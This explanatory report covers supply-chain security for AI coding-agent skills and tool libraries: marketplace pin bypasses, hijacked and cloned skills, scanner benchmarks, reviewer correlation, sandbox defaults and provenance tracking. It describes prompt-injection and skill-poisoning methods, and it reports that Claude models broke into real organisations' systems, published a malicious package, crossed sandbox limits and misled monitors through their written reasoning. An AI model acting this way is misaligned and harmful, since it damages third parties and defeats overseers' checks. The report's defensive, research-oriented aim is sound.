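In July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed shortening the tag to "LLM", and Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put the proposal to other developers. Brauner argued that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, replied in a related thread on the Linux Kernel Mailing List that the tag was already useful for many changes in his area.

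Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that by October the developers had decided to drop the requirement. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor used a model, but that information can now go in the message that introduces a set of changes instead of in the permanent history. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that it will be hard to tell later whether a model introduced a defect.

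Brauner's argument makes sense for the kernel, where a human reviews each change and can judge the code itself. It is weaker for a tool library that no human reads, where recording the model version may be the only way to find related faults.

Few developers disclose AI use, even where projects ask them to. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found that in the median quantum computing project, 0.43% of pull requests (proposed changes) from 2026 disclosed AI use. The median among eight other scientific projects, all of which ask for disclosure, was 4.56%. Both figures are lower bounds on actual use, and one person's disclosures can skew them. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

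The disclosures are often vague too. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) studied 14,300 commits and found that developers often mention AI tools but rarely state that AI wrote part of the code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, notes that many agents work under the developer's name with no distinguishing marker.

Software can sometimes guess the author from the style of the work. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) distinguished five agents across 33,580 pull requests with an F1 score of 97.2%, where 100% would mean no false matches and no misses. But choosing among five known agents is easier than deciding whether an agent wrote something. *Agent or Human?* (2026) concludes that style-based scores can help decide which commits to review first, but that only disclosure identifies the ones an agent wrote. A style test also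 could not recover the prompt or the retrieved material.

### A release that didn't match its source

In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund was investigating unusually slow logins when he discovered a backdoor in the two latest releases of XZ Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. A maintainer who had spent about two years earning the project's trust had published both releases. The backdoor depended on code that was in the release archives but not in the public repository.

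A user who compared the archive with the repository could have found the extra code. But release archives often contained automatically generated files that the repository lacked, so a difference alone wouldn't have looked alarming.

A Build L1 record is meant to catch a package built from the wrong source, but this maintainer controlled the releases and could have forged one. Build L3 would have been a much stronger safeguard. A hosted service would have built the archive from the public source, so the attacker would have had to put the missing code in the repository, where other developers could see it. Even then they might have overlooked it, since nobody had noticed the other parts of the backdoor already in the repository. Signatures didn't help because the attacker signed the releases.

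### A pinned version that agents didn't check

Coding agents can use online marketplaces to install plugins, which are add-ons that may contain skills. A marketplace can *pin* a plugin by recording the hash of the commit that someone reviewed, so that every agent installs only that version.

In September 2026 the security company AIR showed that this protection didn't work in four leading agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never checked that the installed code matched it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The user didn't have to do anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default.

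The missing safeguard was a check that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a one-line fix. Anthropic and OpenAI had already released it when AIR published its findings. Microsoft had not, and Google chose to retire Gemini CLI without fixing it. Bai and colleagues' robot experiments had included an equivalent check.

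AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says was unaffected, so it has an interest in making the problem sound serious. But the two patches confirm the flaw was real. AIR also points out that marketplaces couldn't have fully solved the problem, because the agent does the installing. Better attestations wouldn't have solved it either.

Red Hat (2026) described plugin updates in August that used neither a pinned version nor a hash, so a user who reinstalled a plugin received the newest version. This is most dangerous when a repository changes hands. AIR reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked this way, affecting 134,000 agents. An agent that checked a pin would have kept running the reviewed version.

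Even a correctly checked pin covers only the files in the package. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AIR gained control of more than 26,000 agents through a skill whose files were harmless. The skill sent agents to a web page for instructions, and AIR changed that page after the skill had passed review, which left the skill's hash unchanged. AIR found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5%) rely on at least one outside source of instructions that could change in this way. Copying those instructions into the skill before review would let the pin cover them.

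Software packages that a skill downloads when it runs pose the same problem. If the skill doesn't specify a version, someone can publish a harmful version after the review. Li and colleagues point out that pinning each package to a specific version would prevent this with almost no effort from the skill's author.

### Clones with large download counts

In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign that the security firm Zenity Labs had uncovered on the skills.sh registry. Attackers published harmless clones of existing skills under similar names, waited until enough people had downloaded them, and then added code to steal passwords and keys.

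One family of clones recorded more than 1.7 million installations. Zenity couldn't say how many victims that represented, and some of the installations probably took place before the harmful code was added. The figure is better evidence that download counts are a poor guide to safety than of how much damage the campaign did.

A verified publisher name would have helped users tell a clone from the original, but Li and colleagues report that no skill marketplace ties publication to a verified identity. In an earlier campaign on ClawHub, which involved at least 1,184 malicious skills, an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Stricter practice is feasible, since at least one curated registry already scans and signs skills before distributing them. But a verified name mainly protects users who know which publisher to expect, and it would not have exposed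 the XZ backdoor, which came from a maintainer's genuine account.

Tying the user's approval to the skill's hash would have been the best safeguard against the code that arrived later. At present, users approve a skill by name, and their approval carries over to whatever its publisher adds. With approval tied to the hash, an agent would have to ask before using the changed version. But users would then have to approve every update, and people who see many such requests tend to accept them without reading. Li and colleagues suggest asking only when a change is large enough, although a few words can make a skill harmful.

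The platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them. Copies remained on users' machines and in other collections, because the skill format gives a registry no way to withdraw installed copies. An owner who has recorded the hash of every imported skill can search for exact copies, but that search won't find tools into which an agent has copied a skill's code.

### Packages that models invented

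Models sometimes write code that relies on a package that doesn't exist. Outsiders have registered such invented names so that an agent that runs the code downloads their package. Trent cites research that documented many names an attacker could claim.

Signatures and attestations offer almost no protection here, because the owner's mistake was choosing the outsider's package. That package can be unaltered, correctly signed and built at L3 from exactly the source its record names.

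Li and colleagues propose that registries check whether every package a skill mentions exists, and that authors pin versions when they write the skill. Pinning exposes an invented name immediately if nobody has registered it, because there is no version to pin. If an outsider has already registered a harmful package under that name, both checks succeed and the pin locks it in. An allowlist, which lets agents install only packages that someone has approved, works in either case, but agents have to wait for approval whenever a tool needs a new package.

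A model has also filled such a gap itself, in one of the security tests in which Claude models reached real systems. According to Trent, Claude Mythos 5 found set-up instructions that named a Python package that didn't exist. It believed it was in a simulation and published a harmful package under that name on PyPI, the main public registry for Python. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. An allowlist would have protected most systems that had no reason to install the package. It is less useful for systems that examine packages nobody has approved yet, such as the security company's scanner that was one of the 15.

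## Code review and scanning in practice

Pinning a version can ensure that an agent installs the approved file, but the value of that approval depends on how carefully the file was examined. A library owner can scan a tool with a program, test it, have a person read the code, or ask another model to review it.

### What each check examines

Suppose the function that adds up invoices has four faults. It uses an outdated package, gets negative amounts wrong, sends a copy of every invoice to an outside address, and lowers the total for one particular customer.

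| Fault | Does static analysis find it? | Do tests find it? | Does a human or model reviewer find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated package | Yes | No | Only by looking up the version |
| Negative amounts | Rarely | If a test includes one | If the reviewer thinks of the case |
| Copies sent outside | Often | Only if the test records network traffic | Often |
| Lower total for one customer | Rarely | Only if a test uses that customer | If the condition is readable in the code |

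*Static analysis* examines code without running it, by searching for known patterns, looking up package versions and tracing where data goes. It is fast and takes little compute, but it can't check a total without knowing the correct value. Tests compare actual results with expected ones, so they are the most direct way to find wrong answers. However, the 3/n bound on the failure rate holds only if the test inputs resemble live ones.

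A human reviewer can check whether code does anything its purpose doesn't require, such as a function that adds numbers but connects to the internet. A model can do the same, and it can read every file of every tool at little cost. But the owner has to request a review explicitly, because models that were told only to turn a project into a tool rarely refused when the project contained hidden malicious code. Checking tools one at a time, by any method, can miss harm that arises only when they are used together.

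### Scanners tested on the same skills

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) argues that scanners were hard to compare because each developer had tested on different data. The researchers ran 12 scanner set-ups on the same 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks and 27 from the scanners' own test suites. A model wrote the other 3,214, and the researchers kept only those that behaved maliciously when an agent used them in a sandbox. For the harmless set, they used the most downloaded skills on ClawHub.

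The table shows seven of the 12 set-ups.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a model | Rules and a model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
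| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The three scanners with the best detection rates all use a model. Harmless skills may also install a helper program or ask for a password, so a scanner has to judge whether the action fits the skill's purpose. Scanners that rely on fixed rules can't do this well, and they either miss most attacks or, like SkillScan-Security, flag most harmless skills too.

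Attacks written as instructions were harder to find than attacks in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those with malicious instructions, and Cisco's rules caught only 18.7% of skills with malicious instructions. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest scanner also "collapses" on such attacks, but in the detailed results Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of them.

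The ranking changes completely if only real attacks count. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills, compared with 21.6% of the whole set. Most of the real ones tried to install known kinds of malware, which antivirus engines are built to recognise. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of that group but only three of the 33 real skills that stole passwords or keys. A scanner's good record against recent campaigns is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the next one.

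Some features of the benchmark could favour certain scanners. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's security screening, so a scanner that works like ClawHub's would raise few false alarms on them. GPT-5.4 mini helped confirm that the generated attacks worked, and it also powered AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner. Any advantage this gave them did not put them ahead of Sentry's scanner, which used Claude Haiku 4.5.

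Guo and colleagues also tried tools made for other purposes. Scanners for ordinary software packages look mainly at code, while prompt-injection detectors look for manipulative text, so each covers only half of a skill. Some combinations of a scanner and a detector caught every malicious skill but also flagged most of the harmless ones. One detector caught every malicious skill on its own, but only because it flagged all 7,944 skills.

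### Why most warnings are false alarms

Half of the benchmark's skills are malicious, but the registry survey that ran suspicious skills in a sandbox found that only roughly 0.2% of the registry's skills were. At that rate, a registry of 10,000 skills would contain 20 malicious ones. If Sentry's scanner performed as it did on the benchmark, it would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 2,340 harmless skills, so only about one warning in 120 would be real. At five minutes per warning, a person would need almost 200 hours to check them all.

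VirusTotal would flag about ten harmless skills and catch four of the 20 malicious ones. If the attacks resembled recent real ones, it would catch about 18. An owner with little time could reasonably start with VirusTotal, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

False alarms are probably less of a burden in a private library that imports few skills, because an owner who adds ten skills a month can look into two or three warnings. But a missed attack can spread further there if agents copy code from the library into new tools. AI-Infra-Guard's miss rate of 13.4% would fall just under the 14% limit from the epidemic model's worst case, but only if the scanner did as well on copied code as on this benchmark.

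### Code that looks normal

A scanner that doesn't use a model misses some attacks, and better rules can't easily fix this. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a static scanner that gives each skill a risk score based on five kinds of evidence, such as dangerous commands, unusual data and code that sends private files to the network. They tested it on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones, which they made mostly by adding attacks to real skills.

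At its normal threshold, the scanner caught 62.4% of the malicious skills, and 63.4% of its warnings were correct. That works out to about 96 false alarms, or 4.8% of the harmless skills. In a second evaluation, which split the data into five parts, the detection rate was almost the same, but 89.4% of the warnings were correct, which implies roughly 20 false alarms. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the false alarm rate is uncertain.

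The scanner caught 92.9% of the skills that sent data out, but none of the 11 that destroyed files or damaged their permissions. The destructive skills used commands that also appear in legitimate clean-up scripts. Whether deleting a folder is harmful depends on its contents and what the user wanted, which the code doesn't show. The scanner also caught only five of 12 prompt injections, because an instruction in plain English leaves little trace in code. These groups are small, and by the formula for clean tests, 11 misses in a row can't rule out a detection rate as high as 24%.

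The scanner's advantage is speed. It processed the main instruction files of 138,133 public skills in about 16 minutes, or 142 per second, and flagged 1.75% of them. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools. Chen and colleagues suggest passing only suspicious skills to a model, which would cost about a fiftieth as much as having a model review everything.

That saving means missing more attacks, because the model never reviews the tools that the first scan lets through. If the first scan catches 62.4% of attacks and the model catches 98.4% of those, together they catch about 61%. The owner of a small library would do better to have a model review every tool. At a few cents each, the reviews would cost little compared with the $2 that a tool cost to write in the earlier example.

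### A page that changed after the scan

AIR's experiment with the harmless skill shows a limit of even a perfect scanner. In June 2026, AIR published a skill that claimed to build web pages with a Google design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones skills.sh uses.

The scanners checked only the skill's harmless files, not the web page that AIR later changed. At first this page led to the tool's genuine documentation. After the change, agents that followed the page's instructions ran a script that only sent AIR the user's email address. A real attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach a company's internal systems.

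Nobody has confirmed AIR's figure of about 26,000 agents or its claim that it could have taken full control of them. AIR sells security products and ended its account by promoting its skill marketplace. The weakness itself isn't in doubt, because others have also demonstrated it.

The skill also looked popular because AIR had added it to an existing collection with around 36,000 GitHub stars, which the skill's listing inherited. People had given those stars to the collection, so they were no evidence that anyone had checked the new skill.

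A review doesn't cover later changes to instructions that a skill loads from an outside source. Scanning the skill again every night would still leave agents exposed for up to a day after a change. An owner can avoid this exposure by copying the instructions into the skill, or by rejecting the skill if copying them isn't practical.

Attackers can also keep revising a skill before the review until it passes, as Trail of Bits pointed out. Three weeks before AIR's experiment, the firm got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. If a scanner caught 98.4% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one of 100 versions through (1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.80). An attacker who learned from each rejection would need fewer versions for the same chance.

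### Whether a second model is an independent reviewer

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. More generally, if they miss fractions a and b and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

With a correlation of 0.5, 55 of 1,000 faulty tools (5.5%) would get past both reviewers, instead of 10 (1%).

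Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment shows why an owner can't assume that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without working together, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different programmers got them wrong.

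The experiment was about people writing programs, not reviewing them, and a reviewer may spot a mistake in someone else's code that they would have made themselves. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that two models will miss different things just because they work separately. If the request for the invoice function never mentions negative amounts, both the author model and the reviewer may overlook them.

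Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Choosing a reviewer model from another developer therefore helps, but perhaps less as models improve.

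Models can also be biased judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reported that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, extending earlier findings that models favour their own output. In code review, this bias could make a reviewer too lenient towards a tool written by the same or a similar model. Judges' errors may also depend on what their answers would lead to, as they did in the 2026 experiment in which Claude models misjudged transcripts to protect values they shared with the author.

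Model review can still be useful. In the experiments on insecure code, agents found most of the vulnerabilities in their own work when asked to recheck it, and different models avoided different flaws.

Combining different kinds of check may help more than adding another model. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills with Claude Opus 4.6 and recorded whether the model recognised the threat. It did so for 69.3% of attacks in code, and their static scanner caught 67.5%. The two had different strengths:

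| Type of attack | Static scanner | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data concealed inside other content | 92.9% | 55.6% |
| Running a supplied program file | 42.1% | 84.2% |

The scanner and Claude together would catch about 90% of the attacks if their misses were independent (1 − 0.325 × 0.307 ≈ 0.90). The researchers didn't measure the overlap, and they call the comparison preliminary. Claude was also using the skills rather than reviewing them, and sometimes carried out part of an attack after recognising it. In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 29.6% of attacks in code, so the choice of model matters a lot.

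An owner can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by planting known flaws in copies of real tools and counting how many of one reviewer's misses the other catches. That count is more useful than either reviewer's overall score.

### Model review of Anthropic's own code

Anthropic's risk reports describe how one company combines these checks. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic lists three that apply to proposed code changes:

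- People review code before it enters the shared codebases. This covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly for model development and infrastructure, but only some research code.
- A Claude model looks for common errors, obvious security flaws, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does.
- Where appropriate, automatic tests check that a security rule still holds, such as that two machines that shouldn't exchange network traffic can't do so.

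Tests of security rules would suit a tool library well because they don't require anyone to know the correct output for each input. For instance, after every revision, a test could confirm that the invoice function still can't reach the internet.

By April, Anthropic had moved the automated reviewer from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Its staff were using the much more capable Mythos Preview heavily for coding at the time, so a weaker model was reviewing some of a stronger model's work. A weaker reviewer is affordable and can still catch clumsy mistakes, but it may not follow the stronger model's most complicated code. The April report gives no detection rate for the reviewer.

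Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides some evidence that automated review works. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. That is a real improvement, because skilled engineers and existing checks had missed these bugs, but about two thirds of similar bugs would still get through. The analysis doesn't cover bugs that never caused an incident, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

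Some of Anthropic's other evidence also relies on Claude's judgment. The company reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another Claude model decided which sessions were successful. If both models overlooked a fault, the session would still count as a success.

### Whether people can keep up

Models can now write code much faster than people can read it. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At the same reading pace, reviewing eight times as much code would turn one hour of daily review into eight. Anthropic notes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read them.

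Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company hasn't published a measure of how carefully its reviewers read the extra code. It says that staff usually check Claude's work and know its common mistakes, such as writing vulnerable code. It also reports that staff have had to correct Claude less and less often over the past year, which could be because the code is better or because staff are less attentive.

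Some evidence suggests that users are inattentive at an earlier stage, when an agent asks permission to act. Anthropic reported in February that its coding agent usually asks users to approve unfamiliar commands, but that this check seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant. This is probably because almost every command is harmless, so people stop expecting trouble. Most users also let the agent change code without asking. Reviewers who check code before it enters the shared codebase could lose concentration in the same way if they almost never find anything wrong.

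Using a model as a monitor still leaves work for human reviewers. In February, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for harmful actions in a sample of its coding agents' work. The monitor caught 91% of 187 subtle staged attacks in a pilot test, and in real use it raised about 10,000 warnings a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, and so saw most of the evidence only through another model's summary.

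A library owner with limited time could have people check a random sample of the tools the model reviewer has approved. If they carefully examine 300 and find no faults, the owner can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the approved tools contain faults that a careful person would find. This estimate requires a random sample of approved tools. Checking only the tools the model flagged would reveal its false alarms but none of its misses.

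## Sandboxing and limited permissions in practice

If reviewers miss a fault in a tool, a sandbox can still limit the damage. Without one, a tool usually has far more access than it needs. Li and colleagues explain that agent software such as Claude Code runs a skill's commands with the user's privileges. A script that adds up invoices could therefore read the user's saved passwords or delete the invoices.

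### What the invoice tool needs

The invoice function only has to read one folder and return a number, so its owner can withhold almost everything else.

| Resource | Access the tool gets | Harm this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Can read the invoice folder, can't write anywhere | Changing invoices or reading other documents |
| Network | None | Sending invoices to an outside address |
| Credentials | None | Using the owner's accounts |
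| Commands | Only its own program | Starting other software |

The function in the earlier example had four faults, and these limits help with two of them. They stop the function from sending copies of the invoices to an outside address. They also make the outdated package less dangerous, because an attacker who exploited it could reach very little.

The limits don't help with the other two faults, the mishandled negative amounts and the lower total for one customer. The owner permits the tool to return a total, and a sandbox can't check whether that total is correct. The tool could also hide invoice data in its output for the executor model to pass on, which is Lampson's confinement problem again.

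### Containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly

A *container* gives a program its own view of the computer's files, network and running programs. It shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let the program escape. A *virtual machine* has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, which makes it harder to escape. It also uses more memory and takes longer to start. Lightweight virtual machines reduce both the memory use and the start time by simulating only a few devices, so an owner can start a fresh one for each run and discard it afterwards.

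Programs in the *WebAssembly* format have much narrower access. They can use only their own block of memory, and they can't open a file or a connection unless the software running them supplies a function for that. The owner could give the invoice tool a function that reads invoices and nothing else. WebAssembly works well for small calculations, but many existing packages need changes before they can run in it.

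Agent software can also apply permissions to each tool, such as letting the agent read files freely but requiring it to ask before running a command. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent software checks these permissions before a command runs, based on the command's text, whereas the operating system enforces a sandbox while the command runs. The sandbox's limits therefore still hold if the command does more than its name suggests.

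A sandbox has to cover the agent's own shell as well as the skill. In the ClawHub tests, most injected commands ran in that shell before the skill started, so a sandbox around the skill alone would not have contained them.

Passwords are harder to restrict because some tools can't work without one. Claude Code's sandbox can give a command a placeholder instead. A program outside the sandbox then replaces the placeholder with the real password, but only in requests to addresses the owner has approved. The tool never receives the password, so it can't reveal it, but it can still misuse the account.

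### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Two leading coding agents have quite different default protections, according to Anthropic's autumn 2026 documentation and the June version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The workspace, including temporary folders |
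| Network access for sandboxed commands | Each new address needs approval | Off, with approval needed for exceptions |
| Who decides on exceptions | A second model | The user |

Claude Code's sandbox, which the user has to turn on, has several gaps. It covers shell commands but not Claude's own tools for editing files and fetching web pages. Sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless the user blocks access. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it. The model can also request to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Administrators can change these last two defaults. Anthropic recommends running the whole agent inside a container or a similar sandbox to put everything behind one boundary.

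By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can't write to the project folder where it keeps skills, so a harmful tool can't rewrite the other skills there.

Tools that run unattended need their permissions in advance. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code deny any action that needs approval in such runs, unless the owner has allowed it or set up another way to approve it. This is safe, but a tool that lacks one permission will fail until somebody adds it. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex can download packages during set-up, then removes any stored secrets and, by default, goes offline before the agent starts. This would suit the invoice tool, which may need to download packages but doesn't need the internet afterwards.

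### The cost of asking for approval

A sandbox should reduce approval requests, because the agent can work freely inside it. But somebody has to configure it for each new capability, which is why Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance".

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, out of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. At ten seconds per request, those approvals would take two hours.

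Some users give up protection to avoid interruptions. A sizable minority at OpenAI had set Codex to allow every command that began with "python", even outside the sandbox. In a library of Python tools, that rule could let nearly every tool run outside the sandbox.

People who keep permission requests on often stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of them. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. The company got stronger evidence from a controlled study that inserted a dangerous command into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. A model given the same job caught it 89% of the time.

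Both companies now offer a second model that decides in the user's place. OpenAI's reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it had to stop and ask the user only three times. In staged tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, though the researchers often agreed that the extra misses weren't serious.

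Claude Code's reviewer makes similar mistakes. Resilient Cyber reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, the reviewer missed 17% of actions that went too far and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Anthropic warns that the mode using this reviewer doesn't guarantee safety.

A reviewer of this kind offers little protection against silent corruption. Trębacz and colleagues point out that their reviewer sees only the actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. It would miss a wrong total returned by a tool inside the sandbox. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

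### Tracking where data came from

Suppose the agent also has to email the total to an accountant. The sandbox must then allow email, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a prompt injection could use that permission to send confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by tracking where each piece of data came from. For the invoices, it would work roughly like this:

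1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the invoices, adds up the amounts and emails the total to the accountant.
2. A second model reads the invoices and extracts the amounts. It can't call tools or change the plan.
3. The software that runs the program records the origin of every value.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against the owner's rules. For example, a rule might require that the recipient's address come from the user and not from an invoice.

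The planning model doesn't read the invoices, so instructions hidden in one can't give it a new task. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this split a strong defence, but also describes an attack that leaves the task unchanged and gives the agent wrong answers. For instance, hidden text might lead the second model to read $1,000 as $100, and the agent would then carry out its original plan with the wrong amount.

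Tracking where data comes from can limit the consequences of that mistake. The owner could require a person to approve any payment whose amount came from an outside document. A sandbox can't enforce this rule because it doesn't record which invoice a number inside the program depends on. But the amount would still be wrong, and the person approving the payment would have to notice.

This protection also makes the agent less flexible. If a user asks it to do whatever an email requests, the planning model can't write the plan without reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* says that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to guarantee where information flows, and suggests a stricter language. If a saved tool reads both invoices and a customer list, the software has to treat the tool's output as if it could contain either, unless the software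 can also track data inside the tool.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own security test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case that the search had missed, and a wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

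The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

| Model | What it did | How it regarded the real systems |
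|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, then used a stolen login to enter a security company's database | Said they were simulated, despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Thought it was simulated, then stopped on realising it was real |
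| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task | Mostly treated them as part of the exercise |

The connection was open, so none of these models had to break out of anything. The earliest known incident took place in January, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until the July review. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

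### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now identified *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and *recklessness* (a willingness to risk harm to finish the task) as faults in the models' behaviour.

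Researchers gathered part of the evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original records. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that were given the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking far less often when the record contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

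When researchers reran the internal model from the point where it had decided to stop, it stopped in only about 5% of attempts, which makes its original decision less reassuring. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model was pursuing a hidden goal or concealing its actions.

The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse, because a model told it has no internet access has a reason to dismiss a real website as part of the simulation. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", so that they still apply if the isolation fails.

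Anthropic also tested whether models would try to get past a sandbox's limits during ordinary software work. The tasks were simulated, and a model could finish them only by crossing those limits.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to cross the boundary |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

Another model ran these tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use. The newest models did better, which is encouraging. Withholding a permission that a tool needs can lead an agent to look for a way around the limit, so library owners should give the agent an easy way to report that it can't finish.

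Monitoring would have caught only some of the incidents. The reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. A separate monitor that reads records afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the record. The monitor had relied on the model's claim that everything was simulated. An owner who asks a model to review a tool should therefore consider hiding, at first, the explanation from the model that wrote it.

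### Checking that the sandbox works

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm the isolation before every evaluation, have the model look for ways out under close supervision, monitor each run as it happens, and check that each exercise can be solved within its limits. Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own sandboxes. Models had used some of them but did not compromise any outside system.

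Because all four incidents took place in exercises from one supplier, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a supply chain problem. A library owner who runs tools on another company's servers is in a similar position, because that company's assurance doesn't show that the isolation works. However, METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

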